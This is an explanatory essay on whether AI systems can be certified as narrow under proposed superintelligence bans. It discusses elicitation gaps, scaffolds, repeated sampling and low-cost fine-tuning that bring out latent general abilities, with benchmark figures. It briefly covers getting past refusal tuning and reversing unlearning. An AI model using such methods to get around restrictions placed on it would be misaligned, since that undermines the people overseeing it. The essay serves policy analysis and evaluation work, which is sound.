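# Latent general capabilities in AI systems certified as narrow

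## What a certificate of narrowness would claim

A narrow AI system does one kind of task well and has little ability outside it. Software that looks for tumours in medical scans is narrow, and so is software that steers a car. A general system can take on most of the intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence usually means a system, so far hypothetical, that would outdo humans at practically all of that work. Some researchers and legislators want to prohibit superintelligence because they expect people to lose control of it, but keep tumour detection and similar uses. That would require someone to certify which systems are narrow.

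A test shows what a system did with the instructions and software it had at the time. Users may later find better instructions, connect the system to other programs or train it a little further, and it may then succeed at tasks it failed during certification. A useful certificate has to cover at least some of those later changes.

### The exemption and its missing test

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a full draft treaty with commentary. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, track the chips needed for such training and restrict research that advances toward superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as any AI whose superhuman cognitive performance would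 let it "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

Two of the articles contain exemptions for narrow AI. Article IV, which covers training, lets the agreement's technical body authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General deems safe, subject to a veto by either the United States or China. A carve-out allows a developer to train past the general ceiling of 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training computation) if the technical body oversees the run. For medium-sized runs, a carve-out can create a presumption of approval.

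Article VIII leaves application-specific research free as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The fields it lists are medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and "robotics for specific tasks", with room for other specialised applications. The article words the condition in two ways. Its opening paragraph exempts research that does not advance general capabilities "toward ASI levels" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), but the next paragraph omits those words. A drug-discovery project that raised a model's general ability some distance could still be exempt under the first wording, but any rise would seem to disqualify it under the second.

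Both articles classify activities by purpose. That is a reasonable way to write a treaty, but whatever the developer's purpose, the finished model has all the abilities its training produced, including ones nobody wanted. For a company that sincerely wants a drug-discovery model, the cheapest way to get one may be to start from a model trained on a large part of the internet. Neither article contains a test that would distinguish the resulting model from a general one.

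The draft does give inspectors some of what they would need to build such a test. For the larger runs, the technical body can demand copies of the model during and after training and can require evaluations, although the stated purpose of those evaluations is to decide whether the agreement's thresholds need revising. Scher and colleagues expect some projects to be hard to distinguish from restricted research, and they suggest embedding American and Chinese auditors in them. In their commentary, they write that they would rather have limited training by the capabilities of the trained system, but chose to limit it by computation because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities in advance. The technical body grants exemptions before training starts, so it has no trained model to test when it decides.

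*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a workshop paper on how inspectors could check compliance with research limits of this kind, also explicitly leaves open where the boundary of restricted research should lie. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. Banning superintelligence while still pursuing those breakthroughs would require a way to tell the two kinds of system apart.

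### What the certifier has in front of it

Suppose a company sells chemists an AI model that predicts the properties of compounds, suggests solvents and explains why a reaction gave a poor yield. The company wants a certificate that the model is good for chemistry only. Both the company and the figures given for it below are invented.

The company started from a *base model*, which has been through its first large training run but has not yet been tuned for a particular use. In that run, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of an enormous body of text, and a computer slightly adjusts the model's *weights* after each error. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model responds. The text includes chemistry, but also court judgments, computer programs and chess commentary, and a model that learns to predict it tends to gain some competence in all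 of them.

The company then *fine-tuned* the model, which means it trained the existing model further on a comparatively small amount of data. This data consisted of solved chemistry problems and examples in which the model politely declines every other subject. Finally, the company wrote a *scaffold* (many engineers call it a harness), which is the software around a model, such as prompts, tools, memory and retry loops, that uses the model's outputs to carry out tasks. The chemistry model's scaffold puts fixed instructions before each question, gives the model access to a database of compounds, and rejects any question in which a filter finds no chemistry.

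This product might score 4 per cent on a certifier's programming examination. The model may have no programming ability, or it may have plenty but be fine-tuned to decline, or the filter may have blocked the questions before they reached it. The certifier cannot tell which from the score alone. Finding out takes *elicitation*, the effort to get the best performance a model can give on a task. If the certifier removes the filter, rewrites the instructions and adds a few worked examples, and the score rises to 50 per cent, then the product had an *elicitation gap* of 46 points. This is the difference between the score a test records and the score the same model reaches with more effort. Programming was then a *latent capability*, an ability that ordinary tests do not show but that a small change to prompt, scaffold or weights brings out.

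A competitor could train a model from scratch on chemical data alone. It might also score 4 per cent, and no amount of rewriting the instructions would change that score much. A certifier who relied on the initial score would give both companies the same certificate.

The first company could also try to remove the programming ability through *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove a particular body of knowledge from a finished model. Whether this has worked depends partly on the model's *tamper resistance*, which is the amount of further training needed to bring back a removed or blocked ability.

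The MIRI draft treats these operations unevenly. Its definition of a training run includes fine-tuning, so any change to the weights counts as training. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that does not alter the weights, such as prompting. *Article II*, a sister treaty text on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, has the same exclusion. But in the commentary on Article XIII, Scher and colleagues note that new prompting methods could make an old AI perform much better on a critical measure, and they want the technical body to watch for this. So they recognise the problem of elicitation, but they do not apply it to the exemption for narrow systems, where it would do the most damage.

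### A claim with four parts

For the chemistry model, a certificate that took all this into account would read roughly as follows:

> The model with these weights, in this scaffold, stays below this level on tasks outside chemistry, even if someone modifies it within this budget.

The *modification budget* is the data, computing, money and skill that the certifier assumes to be available to someone who changes the certified system. In symbols, let M be the model, H its scaffold, B the budget, L the level and D the set of chemistry tasks. Let m stand for any modification, whether to prompts, tools or weights, and m(M, H) for the system that results. The certificate then claims:

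for every m that costs no more than B, and every task t not in D, score(m(M, H), t) < L.

The word "every" occurs twice, and each use claims more than testing can establish, because a certifier can try only some modifications and some tasks. The certificate is false if the model reaches L on any task outside chemistry by any affordable route, but a hundred failures don't show that the next modification would fail too. The "every" in front of tasks also creates a *coverage gap*, the difference between the tasks a certifier tests and all the tasks the certificate covers. Closing the elicitation gap does not close the coverage gap. A certifier might get the best possible performance out of the chemistry model in programming and law and never think to test military logistics.

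Dropping any of the four parts changes the claim, usually into something that is either trivial or false.

A certificate that doesn't specify the model's weights applies only to a product name. The company can then release a new version under the same name, and the certificate will cover weights that nobody has examined. The remedy is simple in principle. The certifier records a digital fingerprint of the weights file, which changes if any number in the file changes.

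If the certificate doesn't name the scaffold, readers have to guess which one it covers. The score of 4 per cent was for the model with its filter and fixed instructions, so it doesn't apply if a hospital buys the model and runs it without the filter. If the certificate is instead read as covering every scaffold, it makes a much stronger claim than anyone tested. Naming the scaffold sets the starting point from which the certifier measures how much of the budget a change uses. The scaffold can still change, because the budget also allows for changes to prompts and tools.

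Leaving out the budget does the most harm. One natural reading of a certificate without a budget is that nobody will change anything, so B is zero. This may be fair for a model that stays on the company's servers behind a form that accepts chemical questions. It means little once the company releases the weights, because anyone who has them can discard the scaffold and fine-tune the model, and the MIRI draft would let them do small training runs without telling anyone. The opposite reading is that the model stays narrow whatever anybody does to it. No model could satisfy that, because someone with unlimited data and computing could train a general system starting from the chemistry weights, or overwrite them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, counts a system as superintelligent if it can "easily be modified" to match humans across a broad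 range of tasks, which implies a budget but doesn't specify its size.

The largest budget worth stating in a certificate is the *from-scratch cost*, which is what it would cost to build a general system without the certified model. Anyone with more than that could build a general system without the chemistry model, so their ability to convert it into one tells us nothing particular about that model. A certifier wants to know how far below the from-scratch cost the conversion becomes possible.

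The word "narrow" has meaning only relative to the level and its tasks. The chemistry model reads questions in English, does arithmetic, and can probably explain a safety notice to a novice. It could not do its job without some ability outside chemistry. A certificate that ruled out all such ability would be false of every useful product, so the certifier must choose a level L and defend it. The level will depend on the purpose of the ban. Someone worried about systems that could overpower humanity might accept a chemistry model that passes school history examinations but refuse one that can plan and carry out a long project on its own. The certifier must also decide where the domain ends. Working out a drug dose might count as chemistry or medicine, and a chemist who asks for a program to simulate a reaction is asking for programming. If the certifier counts such requests as chemistry, the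 exemption will cover a fair amount of general competence.

### Revealed, taught and supplied

If the chemistry model does something after certification that it should not be able to do, the ability may have come from the weights it had when certified, from later training or from an attached tool.

A *revealed* ability is one the model already had. For example, a customer deletes the company's instructions, shows the model two solved programming exercises and asks it to solve another, and the model writes a working program. The weights have not changed, and two exercises could not have taught the model to program.

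A *taught* ability is one the model learns from new training. Suppose Parliament passes a tax statute after a company has finished training its model. An accountant then fine-tunes the model on the statute and several thousand worked cases, and it can answer questions about the new tax. Before the fine-tuning, no rewording of a question could have elicited the statute's provisions, because the model had never been trained on them.

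A *supplied* ability comes from an attached tool. Suppose a customer connects a chemistry model to a scaffold that forwards every non-chemical question to a general model on another company's servers and copies back the reply. The combined system would do very well in law, but it would do just as well if the customer replaced the chemistry model with a short script that did the forwarding.

Real cases will often mix capability that was revealed with capability that was added. Suppose the accountant trains the model on fifty worked cases about an old and widely discussed tax, and the model then handles hundreds of provisions the cases never covered. Fifty cases cannot contain that much law, so the training mostly revealed knowledge the model already had. Tools raise a similar difficulty. A model that solves a legal problem with a search engine uses its own skills to choose queries, discard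 bad results and combine the good ones. The certifier can estimate how much these skills contribute by giving the same search engine to a much weaker model and measuring how far the score falls.

A regulator has reason to worry about all three, because if a system can do what the ban exists to prevent, the source of that ability hardly matters to the people harmed. Scher and colleagues define AI as "a computational system" that, among other things, performs tasks requiring cognition, and a model with tools attached fits that description as well as bare weights do.

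The regulator's next step depends heavily on whether the ability was supplied or revealed. If it was supplied, refusing to certify the chemistry model achieves nothing, because the same tool would serve any other program equally well, and the regulator should deal with whoever runs the tool. If it was revealed, everyone with a copy of the weights already has the ability, so the regulator must control the weights. A claim about weights is therefore mainly a claim about revealed abilities.

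The word "mainly" is there because of abilities that a model can be taught. Two models may both know no law, yet one may need a thousand times as much training as the other to learn it. The faster learner's advantage is in its weights, but no legal test given on the day of certification would detect it. The certifier can measure it only by training the certified model in law and comparing the amount of training it needs with the amount an uncertified model needs.

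## Gains from prompts, tools and repeated attempts

The cheapest ways to modify an AI system change its prompts, tools or number of attempts and leave the model's weights alone. They need no training data, yet the gains can be large. On the same day in September 2026, one model scored 62.7 per cent on a test with one scaffold and 99.9 per cent with another.

### Worked reasoning and examples

A language model writes its answer one fragment of text at a time, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next. If it must reply with a bare number, it has to do the whole calculation with one fragment's worth of computing. If it writes out the steps first, it gets that much computing again for each fragment and can build on its earlier results, with no change to its weights.

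In 2022 researchers found that prompting models for intermediate steps substantially raised their scores on arithmetic and logic problems. The phrase "Let's think step-by-step" was often enough (Khan, 2025, *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*). Developers such as OpenAI now train models to reason privately before they reply, so users rarely have to ask for intermediate steps.

Solved examples in the prompt show the model the kind of task and the form the answer should take. If the model was trained on the subject, the examples mostly help it use what it already learned. A model with no training on the subject may still learn a little from them.

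### Many attempts and a checker

Suppose a model solves a certain programming exercise 2 per cent of the time. It fails 98 per cent of the time, so if its attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability 0.98^k. For any success rate p, the chance of at least one correct solution in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the chance of success on a single attempt, p, is 2 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 18 per cent in ten attempts, just over half in thirty-five, and about 87 per cent in a hundred. A certifier who allows one attempt therefore records a near-total failure, while a user who makes a hundred attempts with the same weights usually gets a working program. The 87 per cent figure holds only if the attempts are independent, and the user benefits only if they can pick out the right answer. Often one of these conditions isn't met, and sometimes neither is.

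Attempts are not independent when they fail for the same reason. If a model averages 2 per cent over a hundred exercises because it solves fifty of them 4 per cent of the time and the other fifty never, a hundred attempts at each exercise will solve about 49 of them, where the formula predicts 87. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula, applied to an average success rate, always matches or overstates the result. The overstatement grows as the model's success rate varies more between problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slow growth of scores across whole benchmarks to this variation. The chance of continued failure on any one problem shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but the average improves more slowly because of a tail of very hard problems.

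The formula's error can be large. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves an average problem in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, 27 per cent of the time. The formula predicts that ten tries should solve 96 per cent of the problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculated 61 per cent from the model's success rate on each problem. The figure is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model, Google's Gemma-7B, helped less than one might hope because it tended to fail on the same problems.

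Gains from repeated attempts levelled off for a stronger model too. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 290 problems of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions whose answers a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), one run solved 29 per cent of the problems, two runs together solved 35 per cent, and thirty-two solved 46 per cent. The last doubling, from sixteen runs to thirty-two, added 1.5 percentage points. Epoch then gave GPT-5 another hundred tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none.

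GPT-5 might still solve the ten problems with more attempts. Epoch AI points out that if a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, the model needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it. A few dozen attempts can't distinguish such a model from one with no ability.

The other assumption is that the user can find the correct answer among the wrong ones. A user who cannot check the answers can take the most common one, but this fails when the correct answer is rare. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study of repeated sampling, found that majority voting stops improving for this reason. With enough samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produces at least one correct answer for 98 per cent of the MATH problems, but Iyengar reports that the accuracy of majority voting stays near 43 per cent. If the model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the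 vote more likely to select it.

A checker that makes mistakes puts a ceiling on success. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also accepts a wrong one with probability f, and that the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. A formula that Iyengar derives then gives the chance of submitting a right answer as

(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k), where s = p + f(1 − p).

Here s is the chance that the checker accepts any given attempt. For the model with the 2 per cent success rate and a hundred attempts, a checker that accepts one wrong answer in a thousand lowers the chance of ending with a correct answer from 87 per cent to 84. A checker that accepts one wrong answer in twenty lowers it to 29 per cent, and more attempts will not raise it. Using several AI models as judges may not help much either, since about a third of the wrong answers in one of Iyengar's test sets fooled at least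 six of eight judges.

How much a customer gains from repeated attempts depends on whether they can check the answers. Programmers can run tests and mathematicians can use proof-checking software, so they can get most of the gain. A customer who wants legal advice has no such checker. The certifier has an answer key in every subject, so counting a legal question as solved whenever any of a hundred answers was right would overstate what that customer could get.

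### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares a model's efficiency in actions with a human baseline, and is not simply the share of games won. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it grows long.

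The gap appeared at every level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. These are the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
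| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

OpenAI had described a likely cause two months earlier, after an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and it wrote about a sixth as much text. These results call for some caution because OpenAI was testing its own model and recommending its own interface, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra also support this explanation.

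This is a very clear case of a revealed ability, because the Provider Adapter gives the model back its own earlier thinking and contains no knowledge of the games.

The Provider Adapter was also cheaper than the Standard harness at every effort level. Astra's best run cost about $26,000 in the Standard harness and about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter. If a certifier states a modification budget only in dollars, that budget would not exclude switching to the Provider Adapter.

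ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. That is sensible for ranking models, but a certifier who used the Standard score to estimate what Astra can do would have greatly underestimated it. Journalists have already confused the two uses. Press coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

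### The agent loop and the Erdős problems

An agent loop combines these methods. The model writes a command, such as one to run a program or search a collection of papers. The scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. This continues until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. Tools do exact arithmetic and fetch facts, the memory records what the model has tried, and a checker inside the loop signals whether to continue. Unlike in a fresh attempt, the model can use what went wrong in earlier rounds.

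A larger budget of tokens (fragments of text) gives a model more rounds to work on a task. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models solved around 8 per cent of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only with a budget of at least ten million tokens. It also found that each doubling of the tokens per attempt raised the success rate by about the same amount, so the hardest tasks become expensive to test.

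FrontierMath Erdős lets readers compare budgets on much harder problems. Epoch AI built it with Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues problems Paul Erdős posed or studied. It contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe an agent with a command line, a text editor, algebra software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

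Five models took the test under those rules. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Astra solved five conjectures across all attempts. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

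Repeated attempts helped Astra on only a few conjectures. Lean is a nearly perfect checker, so picking out the right answer was not the difficulty. Astra solved five conjectures, two of them on every attempt, one on two of four attempts, and two on one of three attempts each. A single attempt would probably have missed each of the last two. Astra also made 172 attempts on another 56 conjectures and solved none of them.

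The official score depended on the prices used to measure spending. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. At the true prices, Astra could therefore spend up to $572 on an attempt, and it used $405 to disprove a conjecture that dates from 1931. Adamczewski and Bloom removed that result from the score because its true cost exceeded the $300 limit. With a limit of $405, the score for the same run would have been three solutions.

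The comparison between two and five is rough because the extra attempts changed several things at once. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the conjectures as solved, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The new solutions may not have come from Astra's weights, so they don't measure its elicitation gap.

### How far a scaffold moves a score

Companies and researchers submit systems to the public leaderboard for SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix real faults in software. Each entry pairs a model with a scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares entries that use the same model. For models with at least two scaffolds, the median difference between the best and worst entries was 15.6 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks. Among entries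 with the same scaffold but different models, the median difference was 12 points, so changing the scaffold affected scores about as much as changing the model. Researchers sometimes express such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement.

Some of that difference is due to chance. Five combinations of model and scaffold appeared on the leaderboard more than once, and their scores differed by a median of 5.4 points between submissions. Chance has a larger effect in small tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a trial of 15 customer-service tasks in which GPT-4o's average score ranged from 0.400 to 0.667 depending on the scaffold, and random variation between runs was half as large as that range.

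*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, finds that a scaffold's complexity does not predict how well it works. With Claude Opus 4.5, a minimal scaffold solved 76.8 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and a full-featured one solved 77.6 per cent. Similarly, Adamczewski and Bloom note that on a related set of mathematical conjectures, their paper collection and more elaborate agent had made no difference compared with a basic loop and minimal tools.

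*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that two scaffolds with the same average score can succeed at different tasks. This may not matter to someone choosing a product, but a certifier can't accept even one success outside the domain. The certifier therefore has to look at the best result on each task across all the scaffolds tried, which the average can hide.

### Scaffolds that stronger models write

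Writing a good scaffold used to take a skilled engineer, and a certifier might have counted on that skill being scarce. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, tested whether a stronger AI model could build the scaffold for a weaker one. Their tasks came from four benchmarks on what people in a story believe and want. Each builder model received 195 questions with answers, could write any software around the weaker model, and could revise that software after seeing the errors. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions.

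The weaker model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 0.488 with a plain prompt and 0.763 across 57 scaffolds. It scored 0.912 with the best scaffold, and all 57 beat the plain prompt. When it wrote its own scaffold, it gained between 0.17 and 0.22. The builders checked their work against the 195 questions only about five times on average.

Many of the best scaffolds contained code that answered the questions by rule, without needing the model. In one run the code answered every question and scored 0.879. In another it answered 99 per cent of them and scored 0.903. Scaffolds tended to do better when code or fixed rules answered a larger share of the questions. Qian and colleagues interpret scaffolding mainly as a way to recover ability that the weak model has but fails to use. That may well be true of scaffolds that tidy up the answer format or break a question into parts, but it can't be true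 where the model answered no questions.

In these cases, the stronger model is needed only while it writes the scaffold's code. If a ban later took that model off the market, the scaffolds it had written would still work.

### Elaborate prompts and newer models

There is evidence that newer models need less of this help. Khan tested two prompts on school mathematics problems, a plain step-by-step prompt and a stricter one with instructions to behave as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and not to use common sense. GPT-4o scored 97 per cent with the strict prompt and 93 with the plain one, while GPT-5 scored 94.00 per cent with the strict prompt and 96.36 with the plain one.

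He attributes the reversal to the strict prompt's rules. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-4o subtracted the missing guests twice with the plain prompt but not with the strict one. The same rules made GPT-5 take other problems too literally.

The evidence is thin because Khan queried each model only once per problem, and the GPT-4o result rests on four problems out of a hundred. Still, the finding is plausible, and it suggests that a certifier of a strong model shouldn't expect much from months of refining prompts. A model trained to decline questions may be an exception, because the prompt has to get past a refusal.

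The result doesn't carry over to scaffolds in general. Khan's "Scaffolding" is a step-by-step prompt of a couple of sentences, and his experiment had no tools, memory or second attempts. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on a benchmark for general AI assistants. The preregistered prediction was that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the data showed the opposite. On the harder questions, the most capable of the three Anthropic models gained the most from structured scaffolds, although the models from other companies did not show the same advantage.

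Qian and colleagues did find smaller gains for a stronger model. Gemini-3.5-flash, which began at 0.761, gained 0.110 on average, while GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.262 from the same builders. The scaffold made Gemini worse in 9 of 20 comparisons, mostly on tests where it already did well. Across both models, gains were larger where the model had more room to improve. That would also account for Khan's result, since GPT-5 was near the top of the scale with a plain prompt. Astra had plenty of room in the Standard harness at low effort, and it gained 80 points. A general model that scores 4 per cent on an inspector's programming test also has nearly the whole scale left to gain.

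### Whose ability it is

Some of these gains are easy to attribute to either the models or the scaffold. In 2026 two users got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open mathematical problem. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models then solved it at least some of the time in Epoch's own scaffold, so the ability was not limited to one model or one conversation. In Qian and colleagues' fully coded run, the ability came from the scaffold, and replacing GPT-5.4-mini with any other model would not change the score.

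Tools that compute or search fall in between. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that could execute code, and for a maze game Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no such help. For a certifier, though, most of the credit belongs to Astra's weights, because anyone can attach a free code interpreter, but a weak model with one would not have written those programs.

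Gains from web search are harder to divide between the tool and the model. In Epoch AI's 2025 comparison, a version of ChatGPT with web access solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other model had solved. The web may have supplied an obscure theorem, but the model still had to find and adapt it. Only a run with a much weaker model would show how much each contributed.

Dividing the credit for a score between the weights and the software around them does not make a certificate that covers only the weights adequate. Weights cannot be tested without software, so every score measures the combination. Astra's scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent came from the same weights, so a digital fingerprint of the weights would not distinguish between them. To be useful, a certificate for weights has to cover every scaffold that a customer could afford, including those that nobody has written yet.

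Before recording a score, a certifier can at least make the cheap changes: keep the model's reasoning between steps, attach an ordinary code interpreter, allow many attempts in subjects where customers can check answers, and have a strong model write a few scaffolds. The certificate's budget should then list these kinds of change by name, because a sum of money would miss the harness that cost less to run.

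All the models in these experiments were already general, so none of the results shows a narrow model becoming general through its scaffold. The formula for repeated attempts gives a reason to doubt that this would happen. If the competitor's model, trained only on chemical data, has no chance of writing a working program, then its chance of succeeding within k attempts, 1 − (1 − 0)^k, is zero for every k. It could succeed only if the scaffold supplied the answer from outside.

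## Gains from small amounts of further training

If a model's success rate on a task is zero, more attempts cannot help, but further training can, because it changes the weights that determine the rate. A model that already has some general ability may need very little training to improve. In 2025, a small language model doubled its score in competition mathematics after training on a single problem.

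### What training changes and what it costs

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same way as the first training run, by training the model to predict the next fragment of text, so the main difference is scale. Olmo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, trained on about 5.9 trillion fragments in the main stage of its first run, while a fine-tuning run may use a thousand worked answers.

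Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of expensive memory. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. A language model consists largely of tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. A table that turns 4,000 numbers into 4,000 others has 16 million entries. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin tables, which together have r × (4,000 + 4,000) entries, where r is a number the developer chooses. If r is 8, that makes 64,000 entries, or 0.4 per cent of the original table. An adapter is usually a separate file, so a certifier's digital fingerprint of the original weights would still match after somebody had attached one.

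Reinforcement learning from checked answers doesn't need worked solutions. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program compares each with the known result and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the better-than-average answers more probable and the others less probable. This works only if the model is sometimes right. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average, so training doesn't make any of the answers more probable.

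Coding agents, which are models that edit software in an agent loop, have unusually clear prices. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, fine-tuned Qwen 3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They told a stronger open model, GLM-4.5-Air, that some randomly chosen part of a working program had a bug, and recorded how it searched the code and what it changed. It then wrote the change up as a request, and they recorded a second attempt that started from the request. They assumed a price of $2 an hour for an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI training. Producing the examples and training on them then cost about 19 cents per example. The scores are for SWE-bench Verified, the 500 software repair tasks on which researchers also compare scaffolds:

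| Training examples | Total cost | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 24.4% |
| 400 | $75 | 33.5% |
| 1,500 | $280 | 38.9% |
| 3,000 | $560 | 39.7% |
| 7,400 | $1,382 | 44.0% |
| 16,000 | $2,987 | 46.6% |

The first $75 of training raised the score by nine points, and the next $2,900 raised it by another thirteen. Reinforcement learning cost more. Shen and colleagues estimate that it cost about $9,200 to bring the same starting model to 39.4 per cent with a system called SkyRL-Agent.

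### A thousand examples, and one

Improving general reasoning can cost even less. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 hard questions, each with a reasoned answer written by Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $14 at Shen and colleagues' price. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's score rose from 8 to 15 out of 30. On 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, it rose from 49.0 to 56.6 per cent.

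The $14 does not cover most of the work. The researchers first collected 59,029 questions, obtained Gemini's reasoning for them and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Simpler selection methods gave AIME scores around 30 per cent lower on average. The starting model had also already been tuned to follow instructions, so the experiment does not show how much training a raw base model would need.

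Muennighoff and colleagues got their model to solve two more AIME problems by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning, and they presented this as a way to raise accuracy through longer reasoning. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the increase in accuracy with reasoning length came mainly, and perhaps entirely, from the lower end of the curve, where the researchers had cut the reasoning short. This finding does not affect the gain from fine-tuning.

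In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in mathematics, on a single problem. With the best problem they report, reinforcement learning raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

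The training used only one problem but many attempts at it. Each step used 1,024 attempts, and the longer runs had about 2,000 steps, or about two million attempts in total. The model was solving the problem nearly every time before the hundredth step, but its scores on other problems kept rising after that.

A single problem can't have taught the model much algebra. One of those that worked well gives the wind's pressure on a sail and asks what wind speed would put a certain pressure on a larger one. Before this training, the model usually got every step right except the last, a cube root. The answer key gave 12.8, but the correct value is 12.7, which the model already wrote in 58 per cent of its attempts before training. Nearly every problem the researchers tried on its own brought a gain of about 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems on which the model hardly ever earned a reward,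 as one would expect if this kind of training can only strengthen what a model sometimes does already. Wang and colleagues warn that for some problems the gain may come mostly from the model learning to present its answers in the right format, and that the same holds for a large part of the gain from the full set.

The gains also spread beyond mathematics. Training on a single mathematics problem raised the small model's score on ARC-Easy, a test of non-mathematical reasoning, from 48.0 to 55.8 per cent, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem improves results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem written to combine several subjects works better than any natural one. A customer might therefore broaden a chemistry model's abilities without training it on any question from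 the subject that worries the certifier.

### Random rewards

Wang and colleagues also tried training with no reward for correct answers, only pressure towards more varied output, and the MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues assigned the rewards at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500 with random rewards and 29.1 with rewards for correct answers.

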